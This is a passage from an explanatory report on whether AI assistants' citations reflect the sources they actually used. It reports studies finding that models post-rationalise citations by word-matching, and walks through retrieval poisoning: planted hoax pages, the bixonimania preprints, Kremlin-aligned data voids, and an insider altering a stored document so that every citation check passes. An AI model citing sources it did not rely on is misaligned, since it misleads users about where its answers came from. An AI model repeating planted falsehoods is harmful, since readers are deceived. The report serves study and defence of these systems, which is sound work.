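Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it real search questions that Wikipedia can answer, with five passages for each, and it wrote cited answers. They then took a cited phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and ran the question again to see whether the model now cited the altered passage for it. Adding "Emperor penguin" to a text about something else doesn't make that text support any claim about penguins, so the researchers treated such a citation as a sign of post-rationalisation.

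The model cited a doctored document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when the document was chosen at random. The figure was 57% for a doctored passage that the model had previously judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for one it had previously cited for something else. These percentages cover only the runs in which the old phrase reappeared in the new answer, which happened 63% to 70% of the time.

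The paper's abstract states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured only how often the model cites a passage after someone has pasted the answer's own words into it, which rarely happens to an ordinary passage. Command R+ can also cite several documents for one phrase, so in some of those cases the original citation may have stayed, with the altered passage listed beside it. Cohere's prompt also has the model write an answer without citations and then a version with them, which encourages it to choose citations by matching words.

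The test can also err in the other direction. It would pass a model that answered from memory and then read all five passages carefully to find the best citation, since that model would ignore the stray words, and it would fail a model that took the answer from the right passage but picked the marker by matching words. The experiment does show that Command R+ often chose its citations in a shallow way, and a citation chosen that way is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

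### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite a new passage alongside the original one. In one case, they asked who plays the Joker in "The Dark Knight". The model answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. Another passage was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage from the article about Ledger was still available.

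They also added a control, which is the same run without the planted words, and subtracted its result:

$$\text{effect of planting} = P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cites passage} \mid \text{not planted})$$

For a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited, the second term is necessarily zero. Without the four words, the input is the original one, and because the researchers had the model always choose the most probable next word, it repeats its original answer, which doesn't cite the passage. By the same reasoning, Wallat and colleagues' 57% would need little correction if Command R+ also gives identical answers to identical inputs. Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control for passages swapped in from a different question, and the models cited them in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

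The control made the most difference when the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. Suppose an answer cites passage 1 for the actor and passage 3 for the year of release. The researchers paste the words about the actor into passage 3 and run the question again. The new answer will usually still cite passage 3 for the year, so a count of citations anywhere in the answer will include it. Counted this way, the rate on the four datasets was 100% without planted words, since the researchers had chosen only passages that the answer cited, and 79% to 90% with them. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points, presumably because any change to the input alters some answers. Without the control, the 79% to 90% would have looked like widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations on the sentence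 whose words they had copied, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points.

Their main results are for passages that the system had retrieved but the model had not cited. Besides the original Qwen model, they tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning, in which software checks the final answer and rewards the model if it is right. The table gives the share of citations that followed the planted words.

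| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training for correct answers did not make the citations more faithful by this measure. The only statistically clear difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth. The experiment would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but smaller improvements could have escaped it. The result is not surprising, because a model that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage earns the full reward. (R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its searches, but none for its citations.)

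Khan and Bhuyan describe the original model's rate on the Wikipedia datasets as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. The counts are 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. "Unfaithful" is also too strong, because in the Ledger example the model's first citation, made before anyone changed the passages, may have been faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading too. The prompt instructed the model to answer only from the passages, and the words were now in passage 4, so citing it could be a clumsy way of following that instruction. They didn't check the flagged cases by hand to see how often that reading fits.

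All four models are small. The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. Neither experiment gives a rate for large commercial assistants.

### What sets off the citation marker

Planting words changes a model's input but leaves us guessing about its internal workings. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined those workings in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered simple questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" After writing "Kampala", it could either open a citation bracket or end the sentence. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied one component's internal values from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between the bracket and the full stop.

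One influential spot was the word "Uganda" in the question. Copying the values at that word was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to mark a name in the question when the same name has appeared in the document, and to use that mark in determining whether to cite. The values at the answer, "Kampala", mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. They suspect that the model determines whether to cite in parallel with producing the answer, rather than as a result of it.

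That is still a hypothesis, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. The irrelevant documents were also about other subjects, so a matching name nearly always meant a relevant document. The experiment therefore can't show what the model would do with a document that names Uganda but not its capital, the equivalent of a document about Berlin's nightlife. A follow-up test gives better evidence that the two processes are separable. When van Dort and Heuss strengthened the components involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, and its answers hardly changed.

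### Does it matter to a reader who checks?

There is a good case that someone who opens the link need not care whether the assistant used the source. The test that Rashkin and colleagues proposed does not depend on how the system arrived at its statement. If the haulier opens the council's notice and reads 18 tonnes, he has confirmed the limit, however the model produced its answer. People often write something from memory and look up the reference afterwards, and that doesn't make the reference any worse. Insisting on faithfulness could even leave the haulier worse off. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model answering from memory should cite itself or omit the citation, and then he would lose a link that he could have used to confirm the limit.

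This argument seems right for a single claim that the reader has confirmed, but it is weaker when the reader can't confirm the claim. Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, and the assistant answers yes and cites a 40-page guideline. She finds a sentence on page 3 that agrees and stops there, but page 31 makes an exception for patients with kidney disease. The guideline doesn't support the unqualified answer, and she would need to read all of it to know that. She would like to rely on the assistant having worked through the document for her, but the citation doesn't assure her of this if the assistant answered from memory and picked the guideline because the drug names matched. Van Dort and Heuss make a similar point about people who depend on AI for specialised information because they lack the training to judge the sources themselves.

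Faithfulness also matters when the answer came from memory and happens to match the page. The haulier may check ten bridges, find that every notice supports the assistant's answer, and stop checking. If the assistant took its answers from the notices, those ten checks are some evidence that its eleventh answer is right too. If it answered from memory, they show only that its memory was right about ten bridges, perhaps well-known ones whose limits haven't changed in years. The eleventh notice may be only a week old, and the assistant could give the old limit while citing the new notice. The haulier would discover this only if he kept checking.

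Knowing whether an assistant used the source it cites also helps the people who run it correct its mistakes. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish sources that support an output from sources that caused it. They call a supporting source corroborative even if it isn't independent of other sources. They point out that a supporting source does little to explain why a model wrote what it did, and so does little to help correct it. Replacing an out-of-date document in the assistant's collection can fix a wrong limit that came from that document, but may change nothing if the limit came from training.

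### Exact passages from supplied documents

Features that quote exact passages from supplied documents, such as the one Anthropic offers developers, make it much easier to check whether a source supports an answer. The haulier would see the line about 18 tonnes without having to search the notice.

*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) independently tested an old version of the feature, with a Claude 3.5 Sonnet model from October 2024. The test used five sets of questions about long documents, with GPT-4o as the judge. Citation precision ranged from 82% to 99.7% and citation recall from 61% to 88%, though this benchmark also gives some credit for partial support. The cited passages averaged about 89 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 220 for GPT-4o when the researchers simply prompted it to cite.

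Anthropic's guarantee for these quotations doesn't cover whether the model relied on them, and the model could have chosen them after settling on its answer. Part of what influenced the answer may also be impossible to cite. Developers can attach a title and a note to each document, and the model receives both, but citations can't point to them, to images, or to scanned pages without extractable text. If a developer's note says that the council has raised the limit to 18 tonnes, the assistant may take the figure from the note but cite a sentence in the notice that says only that the bridge is closed to heavy lorries.

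### Taking the source away

A more direct test of use is to remove the cited source and ask again. If the answer changes, it depended on the source. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (2024) scores the missing evidence's contribution by how much the new answer differs from the original. Someone who has uploaded documents to an assistant can try a rough version by leaving one out, though the answer's wording may vary between runs even when the documents stay the same. With web search, a reader usually can't control which pages the assistant retrieves.

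An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact in training or another document may have contained it. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often copies of a fact make this kind of test misleading. One document in the study, a report on voters, gives the figure of 92% in a chart and a sentence on page 7 and again in a chart and a sentence on page 34. About a fifth of the questions in the main sample relied on a fact that the document repeated outside the passage marked as evidence. For financial reports, the share was more than half.

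In one test, four models received six pages each, including the marked passage and at least one copy. With only the marked passage covered, between 76% and 94% of the correct answers stayed correct. With every known copy covered too, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct answers, removing one passage made no difference but removing all of them did. A test that removed only the cited passage would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. The samples are small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, the only recent large model in the test, kept the largest share of its correct answers, but in some cases the value was still visible in a figure or a logo.

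One remedy is to remove all the copies together, which is why *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* groups similar pieces of evidence. Software has to find the copies first, and Yuan and colleagues' detector found only about half of the pages that contained one. Even with a perfect detector, if passages A and B both give the limit, removing A, B or both can show that the answer depends on the limit being there, but not which passage the model used. When the assistant cites A, the test therefore can't show whether it should have cited B.

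*ContextCite* (2024) is more thorough. It removes a random combination of passages, records how probable the original statement remains, and repeats this, typically 32 to 256 times. It then estimates each passage's contribution from the results. This can help find errors, because a statement may be wrong if the passages that contributed most to it don't support it. Copies weaken this method too. Yuan and colleagues found that when a fact had a copy, the marked passage received only about a third of the credit it would have had alone.

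### Rewarding faithful citation

Models could also learn to cite what they use, if their training rewarded it. In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, a 2024 paper on training with separate rewards for answers and citations, models rewarded only for correct answers wrote longer answers to include more of the expected facts, and their citations quickly got worse. *RSAT* (2026) trained small models to answer questions about tables and cite individual cells. When one model was trained without the reward for faithfulness, its faithfulness score fell from 0.977 to 0.117, while its answers stayed about as good. It still cited real cells in the right format, but more or less at random.

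Chuang and colleagues built a reward out of the removal test. Let $s$ be a statement, $C$ all the text the model received, and $E$ the sentences it cites. The reward adds the drop in the statement's log-probability when the cited sentences are missing to the change when only they remain:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{reward} &= [\log p(s \mid C) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)] + [\log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C)] \\ &= \log p(s \mid E) - \log p(s \mid C \setminus E)\end{aligned}$$

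A citation earns a high reward if the model would make the statement given only the cited sentences but probably wouldn't make it without them. Some invented probabilities for the haulier's 18 tonnes illustrate this.

| Situation | Without the notice | With only the notice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the notice gives the limit | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.95 |
| The model also has the limit from training | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
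| A newspaper page also gives the limit | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.11 |

The reward is large when the notice is the model's only source and close to zero when the model could have answered without it. For the reason Yuan and colleagues give, a reward near zero doesn't show whether the model could have answered from memory or from a second copy of the notice.

Chuang and colleagues had a model with 8 billion parameters propose ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They also trained the model to prefer such citations. Together, these steps raised its average score on the benchmark, which combines citation recall and precision, from 73.8 to 79.1. Because the winning citations tended to be slightly longer, the training included a safeguard to keep the model from learning to cite more text. Without the safeguard, precision on one set of questions fell from 82.3% to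 62.9%.

The benchmark measures support, so the higher score doesn't show that the model's citations became more faithful. The selection step also keeps the best of the ten candidates even if all of them score close to zero, as they would when the model had already learned the fact in training. Khan and Bhuyan propose, but haven't tried, a different reward that penalises the model whenever its citation follows words planted during training. That should discourage the model from choosing citations by matching words. But a model could avoid the penalty by answering from memory and then choosing its citation carefully. Its citations would support its answers better but would still be post-rationalised.

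## What happens when a cited page was written to deceive?

An assistant that takes its answer from the page it cites also repeats that page's errors, including deliberate ones. The clerk who typed 18 tonnes instead of 13 made an honest mistake, but someone who wants to mislead the haulier can publish a page with the wrong limit and wait for an assistant to find it. The page exists, it supports the claim, the model used it, and nobody has altered it since its author published it, so the answer to the first four of the haulier's five questions is yes. The answer to the fifth is no, because the limit is wrong.

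### A page with no competition

Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, tested this in early 2026 by writing a deceptive page himself. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had been tipped off that a post on your own website could be enough to change the answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. So he wrote an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal site, which gets little traffic. He claimed that competitive hot-dog eating was very popular among technology journalists and listed results from a South Dakota contest, with himself in first place. He had invented the contest and some of the competitors, and the rest were colleagues who had agreed to appear.

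Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) describes a man who spent 20 minutes writing an article that falsely called him a hot dog eating champion. Within a day, according to Newser, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were confidently repeating the claim, while Claude did not.

The speed shows that the claim came from live search. Developers collect a model's training text well before they release the model, so it can only get a page published yesterday through retrieval. The hot-dog article is also an unusually clear case of a model using a source, because no model could have learned anywhere else that Germain was a hot-dog champion. If one of these assistants cited his page, the citation was faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition, and a reader who followed it would have found that the page supported the whole claim.

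Google's data show practically no searches for the topic, which made it easy for one page to dominate, as Gizmodo noted in *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*. Researchers call such a topic a data void. Few reliable pages cover it, so a search returns whatever anyone has written about it. Germain created a data void by inventing a contest, since nobody publishes a page denying an event they have never heard of.

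A single joke on a website can't show how often this works. Claude's different answer is also hard to interpret, since its search may have missed the page or the model may have discounted it. But Germain only had to publish a web page, not slip a file into a company's private collection or alter a genuine document. Many practical questions are also close to data voids. A small bridge may be covered only by a council notice and a local news story, so one professional-looking page announcing that the bridge has reopened to all lorries could make up a good part of what a search returns.

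### An invented disease

*Scientists invented a fake disease. AI told people it was real* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for Nature, describes a longer experiment in which the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team made up a condition called bixonimania. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), the word first appeared on 15 March 2024 in two posts on the blogging site Medium. Two preprints (research papers that no journal has reviewed) followed on 26 April and 6 May.

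The team made the hoax easy to spot. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates to "lying loser", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy, from "Star Trek", and the results contain the sentence "this entire paper is made up". Even so, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity treated the disease as real, Futurism reports. When Nature asked ChatGPT in 2026, it first called bixonimania "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label". A few days later it answered that the disease was real. OpenAI responded that its technology had become better at giving safe and accurate medical information.

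Taken as a whole, the preprints don't support the claim that bixonimania exists, because they state that they are made up. But retrieval systems usually work with passages, and a paragraph about the condition would support the claim if the model received it without that statement. This is only a guess at how the chatbots went wrong, since they may also have relied on the blog posts or failed to account for the warnings. Omar, a researcher quoted in Nature, says models also make more errors when a text looks professional and reads as if a doctor wrote it.

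Separating the effects of search from those of training is much harder for bixonimania than for the hot dogs. The material was almost two years old by the time Nature questioned ChatGPT, so a developer could have included it in training data. Osmanovic Thunström seems to suspect training, since she told an interviewer that she hadn't expected preprints, "academia's sort of tabloids", to weigh so heavily in "the database". ChatGPT's reversal within days looks more like a change in search results, or ordinary variation between runs. Asking the same models with search switched off would help settle the question.

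The preprint server has since removed both papers, so a new search can no longer find them there, and an old citation to them probably leads to an error page. But removing the papers doesn't undo their effect on a model that has already trained on them.

The hoax also got into a peer-reviewed journal. According to *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, an article on Nurse.org, three researchers at an Indian medical institute cited the preprints as legitimate in a paper for Cureus, a Springer Nature journal. The journal retracted the paper after the hoax came to light. Until then, a reader who distrusted preprints could have been reassured to find bixonimania in a peer-reviewed paper, although the paper's evidence for the disease was the hoax preprints.

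*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) controlled which documents models received when answering common health questions. It found that documents written to misinform substantially reduced the agreement between the models' answers and the medical evidence.

### The Pravda network

Governments have more serious reasons than Germain to plant pages, and they can plant far more of them. In February 2024, Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign digital interference, exposed 193 websites pushing pro-Kremlin narratives across Europe. Riddle reports that the people behind them work from Crimea. Researchers now call these sites the Pravda network, which published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate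 Western AI chatbots* (2025) says the sites only republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources, so thousands of pages repeating a statement may add no evidence for it.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, concluded in 2025 that the network was writing for chatbots rather than people. This tactic, called "LLM grooming," involves publishing false claims in bulk so that language models absorb them in training or find them when they search. In NewsGuard's test, ten chatbots repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses.

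*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study by Maxim Alyukov and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found little evidence of grooming. It suggested that chatbots cite these sites when credible ones have nothing on the subject. According to figures from the study given in flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a polemical but useful blog post, the chatbots repeated false claims in 5% of answers and cited the network in 8%, usually with a warning. Nearly all the citations came from prompts that matched stories found only on the network.

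This pattern fits data voids better than grooming through training. If training on the network's stories had changed how models answer questions about Ukraine in general, its narratives should also appear in answers to questions that reliable outlets cover well. Data voids are still a problem, because an operation that publishes thousands of stories a day will keep producing some that no reliable outlet covers, and assistants will find those stories whether or not anyone intended it.

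### The village of Volnoye

The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), which studies online disinformation, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on such voids for *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). Its researchers asked the models about topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

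An answer counts as repeating a claim even if it casts doubt on it. Claude flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated 60% of the time, compared with 20% for Mistral. It presented them as true 28% of the time, compared with 48% for Mistral. Across all 128 answers, Claude stated the claim as fact about 20% of the time and Mistral about 34%.

One of the questions was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, it had not, but Russia's defence ministry announced in July 2026 that it had. Mistral answered, "Yes, as of August 2026, Russia has taken control". It cited the ministry and added no caveat. Claude also reported the announcement, but added that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it was "unable to locate independent verification". The announcement was weeks old, so both models almost certainly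 got it from live search.

Both answers are based on the same announcement, but they make different claims. The ministry did announce the capture of Volnoye, but if GDI is right, Russia did not capture it. A page carrying the announcement supports both claims, so an assistant can drop the words "according to the ministry" and make a true sentence false without changing its citation scores.

GDI put the Volnoye question to Mistral eight times and got four kinds of answer. Sometimes the model found no evidence that Russia had taken the village. In other runs it reported the ministry's statement with a warning about exaggerated Russian claims, reported it without comment, or stated the capture as fact. Someone who asks once can't know which answer the next person will get.

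Naming the source also helps only if the assistant names the right one. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) includes a question about whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end.

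### Why the audits disagree

Other audits have found much lower rates than GDI's 70%. In July 2026 the British think tank Demos tested five models with 50 claims taken from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries, founded this fake human rights organisation in 2021. It is separate from the Pravda network, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of responses endorsed the foundation's claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026), who led the study, counts 3,000 responses and 437 different links to the foundation's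 material across many sites.

NPR and NewsGuard wrote a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran. In one leading question, they asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had shelled. Six chatbots debunked the narratives about three quarters of the time. The remaining answers included both muddled responses and complete failures.

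The largest audit by far is by two Princeton researchers, Greene and Shapiro. For *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), they built software that generates questions from documented propaganda and from news items about Ukraine. They put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 responses. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of responses aligned with Kremlin narratives even when the questions came from those narratives. The rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the responses that did give the Kremlin's view of events also cast doubt on it.

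| Audit | Origin of the questions | What the researchers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDI | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | Repeats the claim, with or without a caveat | 70% and 71% |
| NPR with NewsGuard | 15 recent false narratives | Does not clearly debunk the claim | About 25% |
| Miller for Demos | Articles by one sanctioned organisation | Endorses the claim or treats it as legitimate | 16.6% |
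| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda about Ukraine | Aligns with the narrative | Under 10% |

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small. Sample size can't be the whole explanation, since a small sample makes a result less certain but doesn't by itself push it upwards. If GDI asked every question eight times, as it did with Volnoye, its 128 answers per model cover only 16 questions. The true rate for questions of that kind could then be about 20 percentage points above or below 70%, but it would still be far above 10%.

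The choice of questions explains more of the variation in how often chatbots cite such pages. The best evidence comes from a single audit, published in October 2025 by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that almost a fifth of answers from four chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state. According to Odessa Journal, that share was slightly over 10% for neutral questions and about 25% for questions with a manipulative intent. Topics mattered about as much. The Insider reports a share of 28.5% for questions about NATO and Ukrainian conscription, but 10% or less for questions about war crimes and refugees. The chatbots and the method of counting were the same throughout, so the questions alone could more than double the rate.

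GDI's result and Greene and Shapiro's can therefore both be right. Let $v$ be the share of questions that fall into data voids, and let $r_{\text{void}}$ and $r_{\text{covered}}$ be the rates at which an assistant repeats propaganda inside and outside them. Then

$$\text{overall rate} = v\, r_{\text{void}} + (1 - v)\, r_{\text{covered}}$$

Suppose an assistant repeats the claim for 70% of questions in data voids and 3% of all others. If 5% of questions fall into voids, the overall rate is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.03, or about 6%. The 5% and the 3% are invented, but an audit can find a low average like this even when the assistant fails on most questions in voids. GDI asked only questions in voids. Many Kremlin narratives, such as the one about the monastery, concern events that reliable outlets also cover, so even questions generated from propaganda will often fall outside a void.

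Different definitions explain some of the remaining gap. If GDI had counted only claims presented as true, its rates would have been 20% and 34%. In *AI-Amplified Narratives*, a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, Siskind (2026) found that AI platforms cited propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. But Siskind counted anything "aligned with the interests of U.S. adversaries" as propaganda, and an answer can cite a propaganda site to rebut it.

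The models also differed. Demos tested GPT-4.1 Mini, which OpenAI has since retired, through the developer API, and OpenAI objected that this was not the public ChatGPT. Newer models aren't always better. NewsGuard found that Claude cited Russian state-affiliated media 4% of the time in audits from March 2025 to February 2026, but much more often later in 2026.

The flyingpenguin post also objects that the Demos researchers never tested whether the claims came from search or from training. 98% of the foundation's audited pages let AI crawlers extract unlimited text, which Miller takes as a sign of deliberate targeting. The blogger points out that a common WordPress plugin adds such a setting automatically, and that Demos's own page about the report has it too. If so, the setting is poor evidence of deliberate targeting, though this doesn't affect the 16.6% figure.

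For someone with ordinary questions about Ukraine, Greene and Shapiro's low rate is the most useful figure. It is less reassuring about a deliberate attack, because an attacker can choose a void, or create one by making up a village's capture, a disease or a contest. Ordinary search isn't a safe alternative. In NPR's test, the chatbots challenged the false narratives more often than the search engines' first page of links did, and the AI summaries above those links challenged them least often. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claim most of the time.

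### Blocking known sites

If the same few hundred sites keep turning up, a search tool could leave them out. GDI tried this on Claude with an exclusion list of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it.

The answers themselves hardly changed. They agreed with the false or contested claim in 10 of 34 cases in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, which GDI considers too few cases to show a difference. The gap is nine percentage points, with a standard error of roughly 11, so the test could have missed a sizeable effect of the list in either direction.

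Blocking the web addresses of Russian state outlets would probably bring a fairly small benefit. Mistral repeated about as many claims as Claude, although GDI never saw it access the main outlets, TASS, RT and Sputnik, so the claims evidently reached it by other routes. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, ChatGPT cited an RT article in three languages through a reprint on an Azerbaijani website. A ban on RT's own address would not have caught that reprint.

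*SWARM* (2026) measured how much a list of banned sites misses. People labelled pages from search results by whether they supported Russian propaganda narratives. A list of known propaganda domains caught 41% of the supporting pages on news sites, 22% of those on blogs and 3% of those on research institutes' sites. Adding more names to the list won't solve this, because 69% of the 251 supporting pages it missed were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers, and few people would want an assistant to ignore all of those.

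Software could classify each page by its text instead of its address. The models in *SWARM* did this with some success, but they wrongly flagged pages that factually discussed a propaganda topic, such as whether Western media censor information. They also missed some pages that supported propaganda only implicitly, especially on the Russian economy.

Blocking can also remove useful evidence. Claude's warning about Volnoye depended on finding the Russian reports and detecting that they all cited the ministry. Without those pages, the assistant might answer that it found nothing, which would be fine, or it might find a reprint that doesn't mention the ministry, which would be worse. NPR did find state-aligned sources more often in answers where Claude failed than where it succeeded. But data voids would produce that pattern even if the sources did no harm, because a void has more of those sources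 and fewer reliable ones.

Developers can apply the same idea to training. TildeOpen's developers excluded the Pravda network and other sites under EU sanctions from the model's training text. This keeps the model from training on the material but doesn't affect what a search tool finds later. No list for training or search would have included Thomas Germain's personal website.

### How much does a correction help?

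Someone can also fill a void with accurate information. In February 2026 Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before it published a fact check, and again afterwards. Most of the claims concerned fake or mislabelled pictures and videos, but planted articles came up too. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, one Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports, but then claimed that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence.

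Over five months, Full Fact listed 33 errors made before its articles came out and 6 made after. One entry can cover several models. In five of the six later cases, a model kept making a mistake about the same claim. In the sixth, Grok withdrew a false statement about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then claimed that he wasn't the mayor.

The fall from 33 to 6 probably overstates the effect of the corrections. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, so there are no error rates to compare. It also had no control group of claims that it asked about twice without publishing a correction in between. Other outlets may have debunked some of the claims in the meantime, and an assistant can change its answer for no visible reason, as Mistral did over Volnoye. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert whom NPR interviewed, finds that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence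 again usually improves its answer.

Still, the fact checks clearly helped, because several of the corrected answers cited them. Grok and one Gemini model used Full Fact's articles to reject a fake picture of burning ambulances and a false story about the commentator Katie Hopkins confronting MPs. But an available correction doesn't reach every model. After Full Fact published its article on an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II Moon mission, Grok and one Gemini model used it to correct themselves, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro still described the picture as real.

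Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company tried them. The objection to the old models is fair, but Google ran its test after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online. The result therefore doesn't show how the website would have answered before anyone published a correction. OpenAI also objected to the use of the developer channel, and added that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image and video files.

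A model can judge claims much more accurately once it has the right correction. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study in which researchers gave models selected evidence about the claims they had to judge. In the best-performing setup, the macro F1 score, a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy that weights each type of verdict equally, rose from 0.27 to 0.90. The researchers concluded that models were limited mainly by whether they had the right information, rather than by how they reasoned about it.

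A planted claim may not have been corrected yet, because fact-checkers have to notice a falsehood first, and they tend to notice the ones that spread. The first posts about bixonimania went up in March 2024, and Nature's report came out in April 2026. For much of that time, there may have been little except the hoax to find for someone who asked an assistant about the disease.

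## Can checks on the document itself catch tampering?

Thomas Germain needed an assistant to find his page and no better source. Someone who can edit a genuine document has an easier job. Suppose the haulier's firm runs an assistant over its own collection of documents, which includes a copy of the council's notice about the bridge. This time the notice gives the correct limit, 18 tonnes, but a resentful employee changes 18 to 28 in the stored copy. When the haulier then asks whether his 20-tonne lorry can use the bridge, the assistant answers that it can, because the limit is 28 tonnes, and cites the notice.

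### Every test passes

The link works because it opens the stored notice. The support test also passes, because a human or AI judge compares the claim that the limit is 28 tonnes with the notice, which gives the same limit, and finds full support. Citation recall and precision are both 100%, as they would have been the day before, when the answer was 18 tonnes.

The altered notice does even better than the genuine one on tests of whether the assistant used the document. If someone removes the notice and asks again, the 28 disappears from the answer, because no other document contains it and the model can't have learned it in training. If the model gives "28 tonnes" a probability of 0.70 with only the notice and 0.001 without it, the reward that Chuang and colleagues designed is ln(0.70/0.001), or about 6.6, compared with 1.95 for the genuine notice in the earlier example. By changing the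 number, the employee in effect also ran the alteration test that Wallat and colleagues proposed, and the assistant passed it.

All of these tests compare the answer with the altered text, so they can't reveal the alteration. If the citation had linked to the council's own website, the haulier would have read 18 there and noticed the conflict. But then he would have been comparing two copies of the notice, which is a different kind of check.

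### Unaltered, authentic, current and true

A reader who trusts a document is usually assuming four separate things about it. Each needs its own check.

| Property | What can check it | What gets past the check |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered since release | A digital fingerprint recorded earlier, an archived copy, an edit history | Errors and lies that the author put there |
| Really from its stated author | A digital signature | False statements that the author signed, or a stolen key |
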